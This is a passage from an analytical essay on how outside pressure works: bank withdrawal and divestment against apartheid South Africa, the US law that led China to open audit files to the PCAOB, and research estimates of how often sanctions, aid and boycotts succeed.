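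The banks also never cut off trade credits, their strongest means of pressure, which financed most of South Africa's $10–12 billion in annual trade. The country's top finance official said that exclusion from international trade and payment systems would "put us on a barter system overnight". The Anti-Apartheid Act exempted trade credits, as did most banks that had stopped other lending. Small private banks in Switzerland, West Germany and the Benelux countries also arranged discreet loans.

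### The cost of losing foreign capital

The rand recovered some ground, but the shortage of capital lasted for years. It limited growth because a country's foreign payments have to balance:

current account balance + net capital inflow = change in foreign reserves

Before 1985, capital worth about 2 per cent of national output flowed into South Africa each year. This let the country run a deficit of about the same size on its current account, which is mainly exports minus imports, together with interest and dividends. During the embargo, about 2 per cent flowed out each year. South Africa had few reserves, so it needed a surplus, which meant holding down imports. But its factories depended on foreign machinery, so whenever the economy began to boom, imports rose and the authorities had to restrict credit to stop it. After a small recovery in 1987, for instance, reserves fell by 28 per cent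 in seven months.

Estimates of the loss measure different things. The US General Accounting Office calculated that $10.8 billion left South Africa between January 1985 and June 1989. The International Monetary Fund estimated that foreigners would have invested another $8 billion between 1985 and 1991, about 3 per cent of the country's output over those years. Trust Bank, a South African bank, put the loans and investment forgone by 1990 at nearly $14 billion.

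Coulibaly compared actual output with what South Africa would have produced if it had kept growing at its 1976–84 rate. From 1985 to 1993, output per worker was on average 9.5 per cent lower and investment 25.6 per cent lower. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the embargo, because the earlier period included the gold boom of 1979–80 and the later one included unrest that would have discouraged investors anyway. Coulibaly replies that political risk ratings were no worse during the embargo than just before it. But in his own economic model, with standard assumptions, financial isolation accounts for an output loss of only about 3.5 per cent, a little over a third of the shortfall.

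Critics of sanctions point out that growth picked up after the United States and the European Community acted in September and October 1986. Reason's *Did Economic Sanctions Help End Apartheid in South Africa?* quotes the economist Thomas Hazlett making this argument. It is a reasonable objection to large claims about the effect of the 1986 trade sanctions, but it applies much less to the banks, because the credit crisis had by then been under way for a year.

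### Did divestment move share prices?

Campaigners also told investors to sell their shares in companies that operated in South Africa. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. In 1986 California announced that it would gradually sell $11 billion in such holdings. By the end of 1988, 23 states and 79 cities had taken economic measures against South Africa.

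Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested whether this pressure affected prices. They used an event study, which looks for unusual price movements when news arrives. In its usual form, the researcher first estimates how a share moves with the market as a whole, then calculates:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

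Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β is its sensitivity to the market. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1 per cent, the share should rise by 1.2 per cent. If the share rises by only 0.4 per cent, its abnormal return is −0.8 per cent. Averaging abnormal returns across many companies and announcements helps separate the effect of the news from chance.

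Announcements of legislative or shareholder pressure, and of companies' decisions to leave, had little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South African financial markets. This was mainly because the companies had so little at stake there. If South Africa accounts for 1 per cent of a company's value, losing all of it should lower the share price by only about 1 per cent. The researchers suggest that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations to investors and countries that cared less about apartheid. Ivo Welch, one of the three, went further in a 2014 lecture. According to the Daily Bruin (2014), he said that even the much broader embargo "still seemed to have zero effect economically", citing the lack of any significant change on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange.

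The finding about share prices is convincing, but Welch's wider claim does not follow from it. Exchange controls made it hard for South Africans to move their savings abroad, which probably supported local shares even as investment fell. Coulibaly attributes part of the market's resilience to those controls and the debt freeze. Investors may also have expected some of the announcements, in which case prices would have adjusted earlier.

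Campaigners also had political aims. Sam Appel, a student who attended Welch's lecture, called divestment a political tool rather than an economic one. The student and church groups that demanded divestment also pressed banks to stop lending. If their campaigns made American banks quicker to leave in 1985, as they plausibly did, divestment had an effect that this event study could not detect. We cannot say how much the campaigns influenced Chase's decision.

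### The Sullivan Principles and company departures

Some American companies first tried to answer their critics by treating Black employees better. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia and a director of General Motors, published a voluntary code for them in 1977. The Sullivan Principles required signatories to desegregate their workplaces, pay equally for equal work, train and promote Black staff, and help improve their lives outside work. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little rated the signatories each year, largely from information the companies supplied themselves.

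The code gave outsiders some basis for comparing employers and gave companies a reason to stay. But a company could earn a high rating even though its Black employees could not vote. Sullivan came to see this as decisive, and in 1985 he gave South Africa two years to abolish apartheid. Apartheid was still in place when the deadline passed. In June 1987 he abandoned the code, called on American companies to leave and urged the United States to impose a full trade embargo.

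Many companies were already leaving. Of the 350 to 400 American companies with direct investments in South Africa at the start of 1984, seven left that year, 39 in 1985 and 40 in 1986. Only 136 reportedly remained by mid-1988. Barclays, the largest British investor in the country, pulled out in 1986.

Leaving South Africa was expensive for foreign owners because they had to take the proceeds of a sale out in financial rand, a separate currency that the government had revived in September 1985. It sometimes traded more than 40 per cent below the ordinary rand. At a 40 per cent discount, with the ordinary rand worth 40 US cents, a factory sold for 10 million rand would have brought $2.4 million instead of $4 million. Hazlett estimated that South African businesses gained between $5 billion and $10 billion by buying foreign companies cheaply between 1984 and 1989.

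The factories also usually kept running. When the Canadian owners of the Bata Shoe Company came under pressure to leave, a Swiss investor bought the business and renamed it Futura Footwear. According to AIER's summary, Lowenberg and Kaempfer found that the companies that left had scored best on measures of social responsibility. Their departure may therefore have made conditions worse for workers. South Africa still lost future investment and foreign expertise, which a change of owner could not easily replace.

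### Sport, standing and business opinion

White South Africans could not make up for the loss of international sport through domestic production. The country had been out of the Olympic Games since the 1960s, and many foreign teams and performers refused to visit. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1985 that the sports boycott had led to integrated playing fields and locker rooms and to contact between Black and white people that had been unthinkable a decade earlier. These were real changes in conduct, although they did not shift political control.

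Harry Oppenheimer, the retired chairman of Anglo American, South Africa's largest company, argued that white South Africans "are not hardened to such criticism" and that moral condemnation was itself an important sanction. Business leaders like him had an interest in recommending disapproval rather than measures that would cost them money. But the financial crisis changed how businesses behaved. In late August 1985, three leading business groups, two of them mainly white, urgently called for political negotiations. Several business groups retreated from their reform proposals under the 1986 state of emergency.

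The opposition's leaders gave sanctions more credit. When Time magazine asked Nelson Mandela in 1993 whether economic sanctions had hastened apartheid's end, he answered, "Oh, there is no doubt" (quoted in WHYY's *Mandela's South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*). Mandela knew his opponents well from negotiating with them, but he also led a movement that had asked for sanctions for more than thirty years. A more cautious essay on South African History Online, by someone who had campaigned for sanctions since 1966, describes them as neither swift nor overwhelmingly effective, but still an important part of apartheid's defeat.

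### Revolt, the Cold War and slow growth

Levy, in *Sanctions on South Africa*, concludes that sanctions probably played a very small role in ending apartheid, mainly a psychological one. He doubts they did more because their economic impact was limited and the political change came several years after they were imposed. He thinks a combination of other causes, including the fall of the communist bloc, better explains the change.

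The timing fits the Cold War explanation well. Botha had a stroke in 1989, and F. W. de Klerk replaced him. In February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall opened, de Klerk legalised the ANC and announced Mandela's release. The ANC had communist allies and Soviet support, so the Soviet bloc's collapse made it look less dangerous to the government. Hazlett likewise argues that the collapse removed the prospect of a radical left taking power. This helps explain why de Klerk felt able to negotiate in 1990, but not what made negotiation necessary.

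Internal revolt better explains that need. It also helped cause the credit crisis. The uprising that began in September 1984 strengthened the campaigns abroad, and the government's response to it alarmed the banks. Without the revolt, the banks would probably have kept lending.

Slow growth is harder to treat as a rival explanation, because the loss of credit was one of its causes. By 1985 the economy had already been in recession for three years, and sanctions made recovery harder. The government hoped to soften Black demands for political rights by improving living conditions in the townships. Hirsch estimated that this required growth of well over 3 per cent a year, which the shortage of foreign capital ruled out. His argument that economic weakness could force the state into serious reform deserves extra weight because he made it in 1989, before de Klerk's reforms.

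Levy is therefore persuasive about trade sanctions but probably too dismissive of the effect of losing credit. The banks' withdrawal did not bring quick political change, but it made a long conflict more expensive for the government and took away one of its alternatives to sharing power. Lending did not resume as soon as South Africa met the banks' immediate demands. In 1991, according to Euromoney's *The great trek back to market*, the country was still preparing its first public international bond since April 1985.

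## The delisting threat that opened Chinese audit files

Congress passed a law that demanded access to Chinese audit files and set a penalty and a deadline. South Africa's bankers, by contrast, had asked for reform without saying which reforms would be enough. China let American inspectors read the audit files in 2022, before any company had been delisted from a US exchange under the law.

### Files that inspectors could not read

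A company that sells shares to the public publishes accounts, and an outside accounting firm, its auditor, checks them. The auditor keeps working papers, which record the contracts, bank balances and explanations it examined. Investors never see these papers, so they cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects audits on their behalf in more than 50 jurisdictions. It selects some of the audits of US-listed companies, reads the working papers and questions the audit firm's staff.

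Authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong obstructed the PCAOB. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), they relied on laws protecting state secrets. Another law firm, Skadden (2021), lists several kinds of foreign legal obstacle, including secrecy laws, data-protection laws and "gatekeeper" laws, which let auditors give the PCAOB their papers only through a local regulator. A gatekeeper law is a claim of sovereignty because it makes foreign inspectors deal with the government instead of the audit firm. It also gives that government a chance to remove pages or cause delays.

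The secrecy argument had some merit, since the auditor of a state-owned oil or telecoms company may well hold papers that any government would want to protect. But the obstruction applied to whole audit firms, so it also shielded the files of ordinary consumer businesses.

Years of talks with China achieved little. By 2021 the PCAOB had cooperative arrangements with more than 20 other authorities, but Thomson Reuters (2021) quotes its complaint that China kept preventing agreements from being finalised or carried out. Accounting Today's *PCAOB says it can’t inspect firms in China, Hong Kong* reports that Chinese officials would say the board could have working papers under a cooperative agreement, then routinely block access. Mondaq notes that the board had never managed a full inspection of a mainland firm. China had little reason to behave differently, because its companies could raise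 money in New York whether or not anyone inspected their auditors.

In 2020, a fraud came to light at Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in the United States, and made this arrangement much harder to defend. American shareholders were among the victims. Inspections might not have caught the fraud, since the PCAOB reviews only some of an auditor's work. But the case showed investors the risk of buying shares in companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act later that year.

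### How the countdown works

The process starts with the PCAOB, which decides whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms "completely". In September 2021 it adopted Rule 6100, which sets out the factors and evidence it will consider (PCAOB, 2021). If the PCAOB finds obstruction, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, must identify every company whose annual report relies on one of the affected auditors. The *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* (GovInfo, 2021) calls a year in which this happens a "non-inspection year" for the company. The original version required the SEC to ban trading in the company's shares after three such years in a row.

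Each company therefore has its own count. A company could in principle stop it by hiring an auditor that the PCAOB could inspect, but any auditor of a business in China would need to do much of its work there.

On 16 December 2021 the PCAOB found that China was obstructing its inspections. The finding covered 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. Only 15 of these firms signed audits for US-listed companies, but they did so for 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total (PCAOB). The SEC then identified more than 170 companies and made them disclose how far the Chinese government controlled or influenced them, so the finding had some effect long before any ban.

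That finding made 2021 the first of the three years needed for a ban. The PCAOB had to decide again by the end of 2022, and a third adverse finding, for 2023, would have triggered the ban. In December 2022 Congress cut the requirement to two years. China had already let the inspectors in by then, so the change itself cannot have produced the concession, although Chinese officials may have expected it. If China refuses access again, the companies could be banned a year sooner than under the original law.

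Only the PCAOB could stop the count for everyone, by finding that it had complete access. A promise of access was not enough.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and China's finance ministry. According to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*, it consisted of a general statement and two protocols, one for inspections and one for investigations. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) called the agreement "only a first step". From September to November, more than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong checking whether China would keep to the agreement.

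| What the PCAOB required | How it tested this |
|---|---|
| To choose firms, audits and suspected violations alone | It chose two firms and eight audits, including kinds that China had previously refused to open |
| To see complete working papers and keep what it needed | It read thousands of pages and set two deadlines for handing over documents, both of which China met |
| To question anyone involved in an audit | It named its witnesses on 22 August and finished taking testimony on 11 November, as planned |

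The two firms were KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the inspections, the staff first selected five audits. They then added two, one from each firm, in which the firm had worked under another lead auditor, and an eighth when one firm disclosed new information on the first day. Neither the firms nor the authorities learned of the selections until after the agreement was signed.

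The PCAOB received everything it asked for, on time and without redactions. It reported none of the obstruction that the American psychiatrists had faced in the Soviet Union in 1989.

With about 200 companies under threat, eight audits were too few to show how good Chinese auditing was in general. But the PCAOB mainly wanted to know whether China would open the files it most wanted to keep closed, so it made sense to pick large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries.

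On 15 December 2022 the board voted to withdraw its finding from the previous year, which reset the count to zero. *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022) reported that this removed the threat of delisting for around 200 companies, including the online retailer Alibaba.

### What the inspectors found

By then the inspectors had noted many potential deficiencies, which the PCAOB described as typical of a first inspection anywhere. Its final reports, published in 2023, confirmed deficiencies. A deficiency usually means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion, but the company's accounts may still be accurate. The reports also leave out weaknesses in a firm's quality controls at first, because the firm has a year to correct them before the PCAOB will make them public.

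Access also made it possible to punish firms. In November 2023 the board announced settlements with three firms in China and Hong Kong. Erica Williams, its chair at the time, said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that two of the cases, both involving PwC, came directly from the 2022 inspections. On Williams's last day, in July 2025, the PCAOB permanently barred Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, and its only partner. Bloomberg Tax reported a $75,000 fine for violations in audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. Luckin's fraud had prompted the Act, and the board could now discipline an auditor over work for the company, though a fine of that size would matter little to a large firm.

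### Access after 2022

In 2022 the inspectors read the mainland firm's audit papers in Hong Kong. This was a concession, because China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post. But it also meant that the test did not cover visits to the mainland, which would be important for the system to last, according to the National Law Review.

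In October 2026, Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's new chairman, went to Shanghai to watch the board's inspectors work. He was the first PCAOB head to visit the mainland, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the visit as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement while Washington examines it more closely.

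That scrutiny had begun in February, when Paul Atkins, the SEC chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). These suspicions did not amount to a finding, and the agreement was still operating eight months later. But the PCAOB reviews China's compliance every year and can issue a new finding at any time if China obstructs the board.

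Some audit work can also escape inspection when a company leaves US exchanges, as a number of state-owned companies have, because the PCAOB then has no more reason to read the company's files. This is tolerable for investor protection, since American investors are no longer exposed to those companies, but it is a failure for anyone who wants to know what the files contain. These departures also make "complete" access easier for China to grant, because fewer of the remaining files are likely to hold state secrets.

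The PCAOB can likewise inspect only firms that register with it. In December 2025 it sanctioned an American auditor for violations that included poor supervision of an unregistered firm in China (PCAOB). Even when an American firm signs an audit report, the PCAOB may therefore be unable to inspect the people who did the work.

### China's version

American officials describe this as the result of pressure, while Chinese officials describe it as cooperation. The PCAOB called access to US capital markets "a privilege and not a right" and thanked Congress for its leverage. After the October 2026 meeting in Beijing, the CSRC said only that the two sides had discussed continued cooperation and more exchanges on audit regulation. Its notice, as carried by Wallstreetcn's *吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯*, does not mention the inspections or the threat of delisting.

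China was using the same language before it gave way. On 5 December 2021, Caixin published a report whose headline cited the CSRC's claim that cooperation on cross-border audits had made positive progress. The PCAOB issued its finding of obstruction eleven days later.

The Chinese version is more than face-saving, because China kept a role for its regulator. The CSRC arranged for witnesses to appear, and the Chinese authorities handed over the documents. China could therefore say that foreign inspectors still had to work through Chinese authorities, though it could no longer use that role to choose the audits or withhold pages.

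### Why this threat worked

The evidence that the Act caused the change is good but incomplete, because none of it comes from inside the Chinese government. The timing fits, since the PCAOB opened three investigations in March 2022, three months after its finding, and the CSRC began helping it obtain documents in April. The August agreement also had a provision for each of the board's three requirements. Chinese officials may also have wanted to reassure investors for their own reasons, and the PCAOB is not neutral about the value of its own powers. But more than a decade of requests without a penalty had failed, so it is hard to believe that China would have opened the files in 2022 without the Act.

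In the inequality (p − q)S > V, the Act raised p, the chance of the penalty if China refused, from almost nothing. Once a company reached the limit, the SEC had to ban trading in its shares, so China could not count on a friendly administration or a lobbying campaign to delay the ban.

The Act also kept q, the chance of the penalty even if China complied, low, which is harder for a powerful sender to do. In 2022 the United States and China were fighting over trade and technology, and China had good reason to expect further demands whatever it did. But the PCAOB had to decide only whether it could inspect completely, and a favourable decision reset the count. China could therefore comply without settling any other dispute. In Eaton and Engers's model, penalties work better when they lapse on compliance, as this one did.

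The potential damage, S, was large. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* put the market value of the threatened companies at between $1 trillion and $2 trillion. The companies would not have lost all of that, because many could have listed elsewhere. But if moving had cost shareholders only 5 per cent of $1.5 trillion, they would have lost $75 billion. The threat worked only because the Chinese government, which made the decision, cared what happened to the companies and investors who would have borne the penalty. Meeting in Hong Kong, with the CSRC as host, made the concession less humiliating and so lowered V, the harm to China from conceding.

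The United States never had to carry out the ban, which is consistent with evidence that threats succeed more often than sanctions already in force. Governments can also make market access conditional on other kinds of openness, and the European Union has a comparable power to restrict AI models. But this pressure weakens when the target finds the market less valuable. Every large company that leaves New York reduces S for those that might refuse inspection later.

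Who judges compliance also matters. The PCAOB does not answer to China or the audit firms, but it is not independent of the US government. The SEC appoints its chairman and approves its budget, and cut that budget by 9.4 per cent for 2026 (SEC (2026)). The chairman, Logothetis, spent 40 years at the accounting firm Ernst & Young (PCAOB's *Demetrios Logothetis*). According to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026), Atkins wants the board to ask whether there is "robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules". Investors can reasonably care about competence, but it is a vaguer standard than access to files. If China comes to believe it could open every file and still face a ban, q will rise, and China will have less reason to keep the files open.

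## How often sanctions, aid, shaming and boycotts succeed

China opened its audit files before the United States had delisted any company. Judging whether that result was typical requires counting many cases, and researchers' estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from under 5 per cent to 56 per cent. Most of the disagreement comes from how they define a sanction and a success.

### Why famous cases mislead

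Thirty years ago most political scientists believed that sanctions did not work. *Economic Sanctions*, a review of the field by Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), attributes this belief largely to studies of prominent cases such as the American sanctions on Cuba. These cases were prominent because they had dragged on for years without changing the target's policy. A dispute that ends in a few months with a quiet concession attracts much less attention.

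Most sanctions disputes are short. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a database of 1,412 cases in which governments threatened or imposed sanctions. About half the cases ended within a year and three-quarters within 2.7 years. Only 41 of those with a known end lasted longer than about nine years.

Someone who knew only about Poland and South Africa would make the opposite mistake and expect far too much of outside pressure. People still study these two cases partly because their governments gave up power.

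### From 34 per cent to 5 per cent

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott changed academic opinion with *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, first published in 1985 and revised in 1990. They counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, which became known as a 34 per cent success rate. In 1997 Robert Pape, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* lists his reasons, and the table applies them one at a time.

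| Cases removed from the list of successes | Successes left | Share of 115 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 35% |
| 8 in which the target never made the concession | 32 | 28% |
| 6 trade disputes | 26 | 23% |
| 18 settled by the direct or indirect use of force | 8 | 7% |
| 3 too unclear to judge | 5 | 4% |

Pape and his opponents disagreed in only eight of these cases about whether the target gave way. Removing those eight from the successes would have left a success rate of 28 per cent. The question with the six trade disputes is whether they belong in the count, since Pape was interested in sanctions with political aims.

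The 18 cases involving force matter most, and the dispute over them is about what caused the outcome. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace military force, so he reasonably did not credit them with results that force had helped to produce. His test is too strict for judging whether sanctions contribute anything. If sanctions weakened a government that later lost a war, as some historians believe happened in Rhodesia, they had an effect even though they did not succeed alone.

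Three of the five successes Pape accepted were over trivial matters, such as Canada's agreement in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. In another, the United States and Canada persuaded South Korea not to buy a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant from France. Pape thought the most substantial success was India's pressure on Nepal, which had bought anti-aircraft guns from China in 1989. Nepal's king surrendered power to a pro-democratic government that agreed to consult India on defence.

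Pape attributed the failures to nationalism, which makes people willing to endure great hardship and can strengthen the rulers whom sanctions are meant to weaken. Iraq's economy shrank by nearly half in five years of sanctions, but Saddam Hussein did not give in. The trivial successes fit the inequality (p − q)S > V, since a small penalty is enough when the target puts little value, V, on what it would give up.

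### What the larger databases count

TIES defines a sanction as an action by one or more countries to limit or end economic relations with a target in order to change its policies. This covers trade disputes, which Pape left out and which make up 48 per cent of the cases. It also covers threats the sender never carried out. Coders worked from written summaries of each case. Morgan and colleagues report the results under three definitions of success.

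| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave way, partly or completely | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave way or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The sender achieved more of its goals than the target did | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The same cases therefore give a success rate of 27 or 56 per cent, depending on how they are counted. Counting settlements adds 192 successes, although the sender usually gives something up in a settlement too. Leaving out the 388 cases that were still going on, or whose outcome the coders could not establish, adds another 10 to 15 percentage points. Counting a sanction as a failure while it is still in force is harsh, but leaving out the cases with unknown outcomes is probably too generous, because many of these obscure disputes may have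 faded away without any concession.

The third definition uses coders' scores for how far each side met its goals. Two coders often scored the same case quite differently but usually agreed on which side had done better, so the database's creators advise using only that comparison.

The results also depend on what counts as one case. TIES records a separate case for each target, even when the sender makes the same demand of all of them. In the early 2000s the United States used threats to get members of the International Criminal Court to exempt Americans from prosecution. These threats account for 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005, so one American policy can noticeably change the results for those years.

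The Global Sanctions Data Base is newer and larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It uses public documents and the sender's official announcements to classify each case as a total success, a partial success, a negotiated settlement, a failure or still in place. Felbermayr and colleagues report that, of the 455 cases in which the sender cited human rights, about 40 per cent ended in total or partial success, 5 per cent in a settlement and 15 per cent in failure, while the other 40 per cent were still in place. Of the cases that had ended, about two-thirds were at least a partial success.

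These figures are probably too favourable. A government that wants to drop a sanction has a strong incentive to announce that it worked. The reviewers also advise caution about official statements made at the end of a long dispute, because the sanctioning government's aims may have changed. When the United States lifted its last sanctions on Poland in 1987, for example, it could point to the release of political prisoners, but Solidarity was still illegal.

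Comparing success rates across different aims is more useful, because the same bias affects all of them to some extent. Sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than those meant to end one. Those who impose sanctions have largely stopped announcing that they want to destabilise a government, an aim that accounted for over a fifth of sanctions in the 1950s and usually failed.

The two databases are not independent checks on each other. The newer one includes the TIES cases, and T. Clifton Morgan, a political scientist at Rice University, helped create TIES and co-wrote the review of the newer database.

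### Concessions that come before sanctions

The selection effect can make sanctions look less effective than they are. A government that would concede under sanctions can avoid the damage by conceding before they are imposed, so a list of imposed sanctions is likely to omit the targets most open to pressure and overrepresent the stubborn ones.

Suppose a sender threatens 100 targets and 40 concede at once. The sender imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 12 of those concede. Someone who studies only imposed sanctions will find 12 successes in 60, or 20 per cent, but the policy as a whole has succeeded in 52 cases out of 100. In general, if a share t of targets concede to the threat and a share s of the rest concede to the sanctions,

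success rate of the policy = t + (1 − t)s

which here is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument. TIES allows a comparison with real cases because it records whether each success came before or after the sender imposed sanctions. The table counts settlements as successes and unknown outcomes as failures.

| | Illustration | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Threat only, target conceded or settled | 40 | 262 |
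| Threat only, no recorded success | 0 | 305 |
| Sanctions imposed, target conceded or settled | 12 | 314 |
| Sanctions imposed, no recorded success | 48 | 531 |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 20% | 37% |
| Success rate of the whole policy | 52% | 41% |

In the real data, leaving out threats lowers the success rate by only about four percentage points. The main reason is that senders often do not carry out their threats. The illustration assumes that they always do, but more than 300 TIES cases ended with no sanctions and no recorded success. Many targets also had no explicit threat to give way to. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013), which used an earlier version of the database, found that 178 of 510 imposed sanctions came without a prior threat.

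Felbermayr and colleagues write that targets change their policies in over half of all cases once threats are included. In the updated TIES data, this is true only if we count settlements as successes and leave out cases with no known outcome.

The selection effect may still be much larger than TIES can show. A government that decides against testing a nuclear weapon because it expects sanctions will not appear in any database. TIES deliberately leaves out such standing threats, because almost every country is complying with them at any time and most never intended to do anything else. Counting every such threat as a success would be absurd, but some must have worked. According to the review, this is why governments keep imposing sanctions that they expect to fail, since carrying out one threat makes the next more believable.

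### Which conditions predict success

Researchers have proposed many explanations of why some sanctions succeed, and their results often contradict one another. For example, some find that sanctions work better against allies, while others find that they work worse or that being allies makes no difference. One reason for the disagreement is that a statistical result can depend on which other factors the researcher includes.

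Bapat and colleagues took 18 factors from earlier research and estimated a separate model for every possible combination of them, 262,143 (2¹⁸ − 1) in all. A factor that predicts success in nearly all of these models is more believable than one that does so only when combined with certain other factors.

Two factors passed this test for both threats and imposed sanctions. Sanctions were more likely to succeed when they would cost the target a great deal and when the sender worked through an international institution. Having several senders did not pass, although in a simpler comparison from the later TIES data, the target gave way in 51 per cent of cases with several senders and 31 per cent with one. The number of senders may matter less than whether an institution coordinates them and stops some from trading with the target while others bear the cost.

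"Smart" sanctions, which target leaders, businesses or the armed forces instead of the whole economy, did not pass either. They already made up about 60 per cent of sanctions in the late 1940s, so they are less new than people often assume.

*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) tested whether threats succeed more often when the sanctions would do more economic damage. TIES coders had estimated from news coverage whether the damage would be minor, major or severe. Among 280 cases that ended at the threat stage, each step up this scale multiplied the odds of success by almost six. One step would raise a 25 per cent chance of success to about 66 per cent.

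According to the selection argument, high costs should work mainly through threats, because a target that expects severe damage should concede before sanctions are imposed. In a larger sample of 556 cases, however, Walentek and colleagues found that the effect of expected cost did not differ significantly between threats and imposed sanctions. They suggest that some targets hold out, hoping that businesses in the sender's country will get the sanctions softened.

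None of these studies assigned sanctions at random. Senders choose their targets and probably make more serious threats when they expect to win, which would make costly threats look more effective than they are. The finding about cost is still the best supported in this research, and it fits the inequality.

### What sanctions do to the people in the target country

Sanctions cause economic harm far more easily than political change. The studies that Felbermayr and colleagues review link sanctions to slower growth, less trade and foreign investment, more poverty, banking crises and political instability in the target country. Some of the damage lasts after the sanctions end. The costs to senders are usually small and short-lived, mainly because senders tend to be much larger than their targets and can choose measures that suit them.

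This difference helps explain why sanctions have spread, from about 200 programmes in force in 2013 to about 600 in 2023. The reviewers argue that even a 30 per cent chance of success may be worth it for a sender whose costs are so low. That calculation leaves out the harm to people in the target country, including those who have no influence over its government.

Senders seem to have become wary of the most destructive measures. Complete trade embargoes affected 3 per cent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s, but less than 0.1 per cent since 2003. The review attributes the decline to reluctance to cause collateral damage, and cites the research on child mortality in Iraq.

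Estimates of the harm are uncertain. Countries under sanctions are often already at war or in political crisis, so their economies might have suffered anyway, and much of the research does not account for this. Trade with countries outside the sanctions also complicates the estimates. China and India took 26 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and nearly 75 per cent in early 2023, after Western buyers had largely withdrawn. One study in the review found that ignoring changes in trade with such countries distorted estimates of sanctions' direct effect on trade by more than 50 per cent.

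### Aid, public criticism and boycotts

Success rates for sanctions do not apply to other kinds of pressure. Sanctions come with a demand, so researchers can check whether the target met it. Donors who fund dissidents, as the United States did with its grants to Solidarity's underground press, are not asking the government for anything, and the money can be worth giving even if the government concedes nothing for years. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare movements that received money with similar movements that did not, which is difficult because donors do not choose recipients at random.

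TIES has some evidence about aid to the target government itself. Threats succeeded more often when the sender also offered an inducement, such as aid or trade concessions. Threats to freeze assets or cut off aid tended to do worse than other threats, but the same measures did better once imposed. Bapat and colleagues found that both patterns depended on which other factors they included, so they are less secure than the finding about cost. They suspect a selection effect for inducements. If an attractive offer persuades most targets to settle early, the targets that go on to face sanctions are the ones it did not persuade.

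Public criticism is hard to separate from the measures that accompany it. A government that imposes sanctions over human rights usually condemns the target as well, and the target may be responding to either. The sanctions databases do little to separate the two. The TIES coders looked for diplomatic measures, such as recalling an ambassador, only when the sender had also imposed economic sanctions, and they warn against drawing conclusions about diplomacy in general.

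Threats can work between friendly governments. In 1991 the United States threatened to withhold a $10 billion loan for housing unless Israel froze construction of settlements in the occupied territories, and Israel's government eventually agreed. Walentek and colleagues measured how closely each sender and target were connected through formal alliances. They found that threats succeeded more often than imposed sanctions between direct allies, but this advantage disappeared as the connection became more distant. They argue that allies can better judge whether a threat is serious. Allies may also have private channels, and the researchers cite studies in which private diplomatic signals affected the target's view of the sender more than public commitments did.

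Boycotts mostly fall outside these databases. The Global Sanctions Data Base leaves out unofficial boycotts, including those that Chinese state media have encouraged against China's trading partners. Consumer campaigns against companies fit its definition even less, because no government imposes them. The same selection effect applies to these campaigns. A company that changes a policy after a private warning never faces a public boycott, so a list of announced boycotts will overrepresent companies that were determined to resist. Share prices, which the study of South African divestment used, don't reliably show whether a boycott worked, because a company may give in to protect its reputation or keep its staff even if its share price hardly moves.

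### Quiet outreach and noncooperation

The research most closely related to how insiders change sides is about elected governments that are dismantling democracy, a process political scientists call democratic backsliding. They use the term "pillars of support" for the organisations whose cooperation a government needs, such as businesses, unions, religious bodies, the civil service and the security forces.

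Pinckney and Trilling's *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025) examines a random sample of backsliding periods from around the world. It records what resistance campaigns and four of the pillars of support did in each period. Random sampling gives failed and forgotten campaigns the same chance of selection as successful ones, which avoids the main fault of studies of famous cases.

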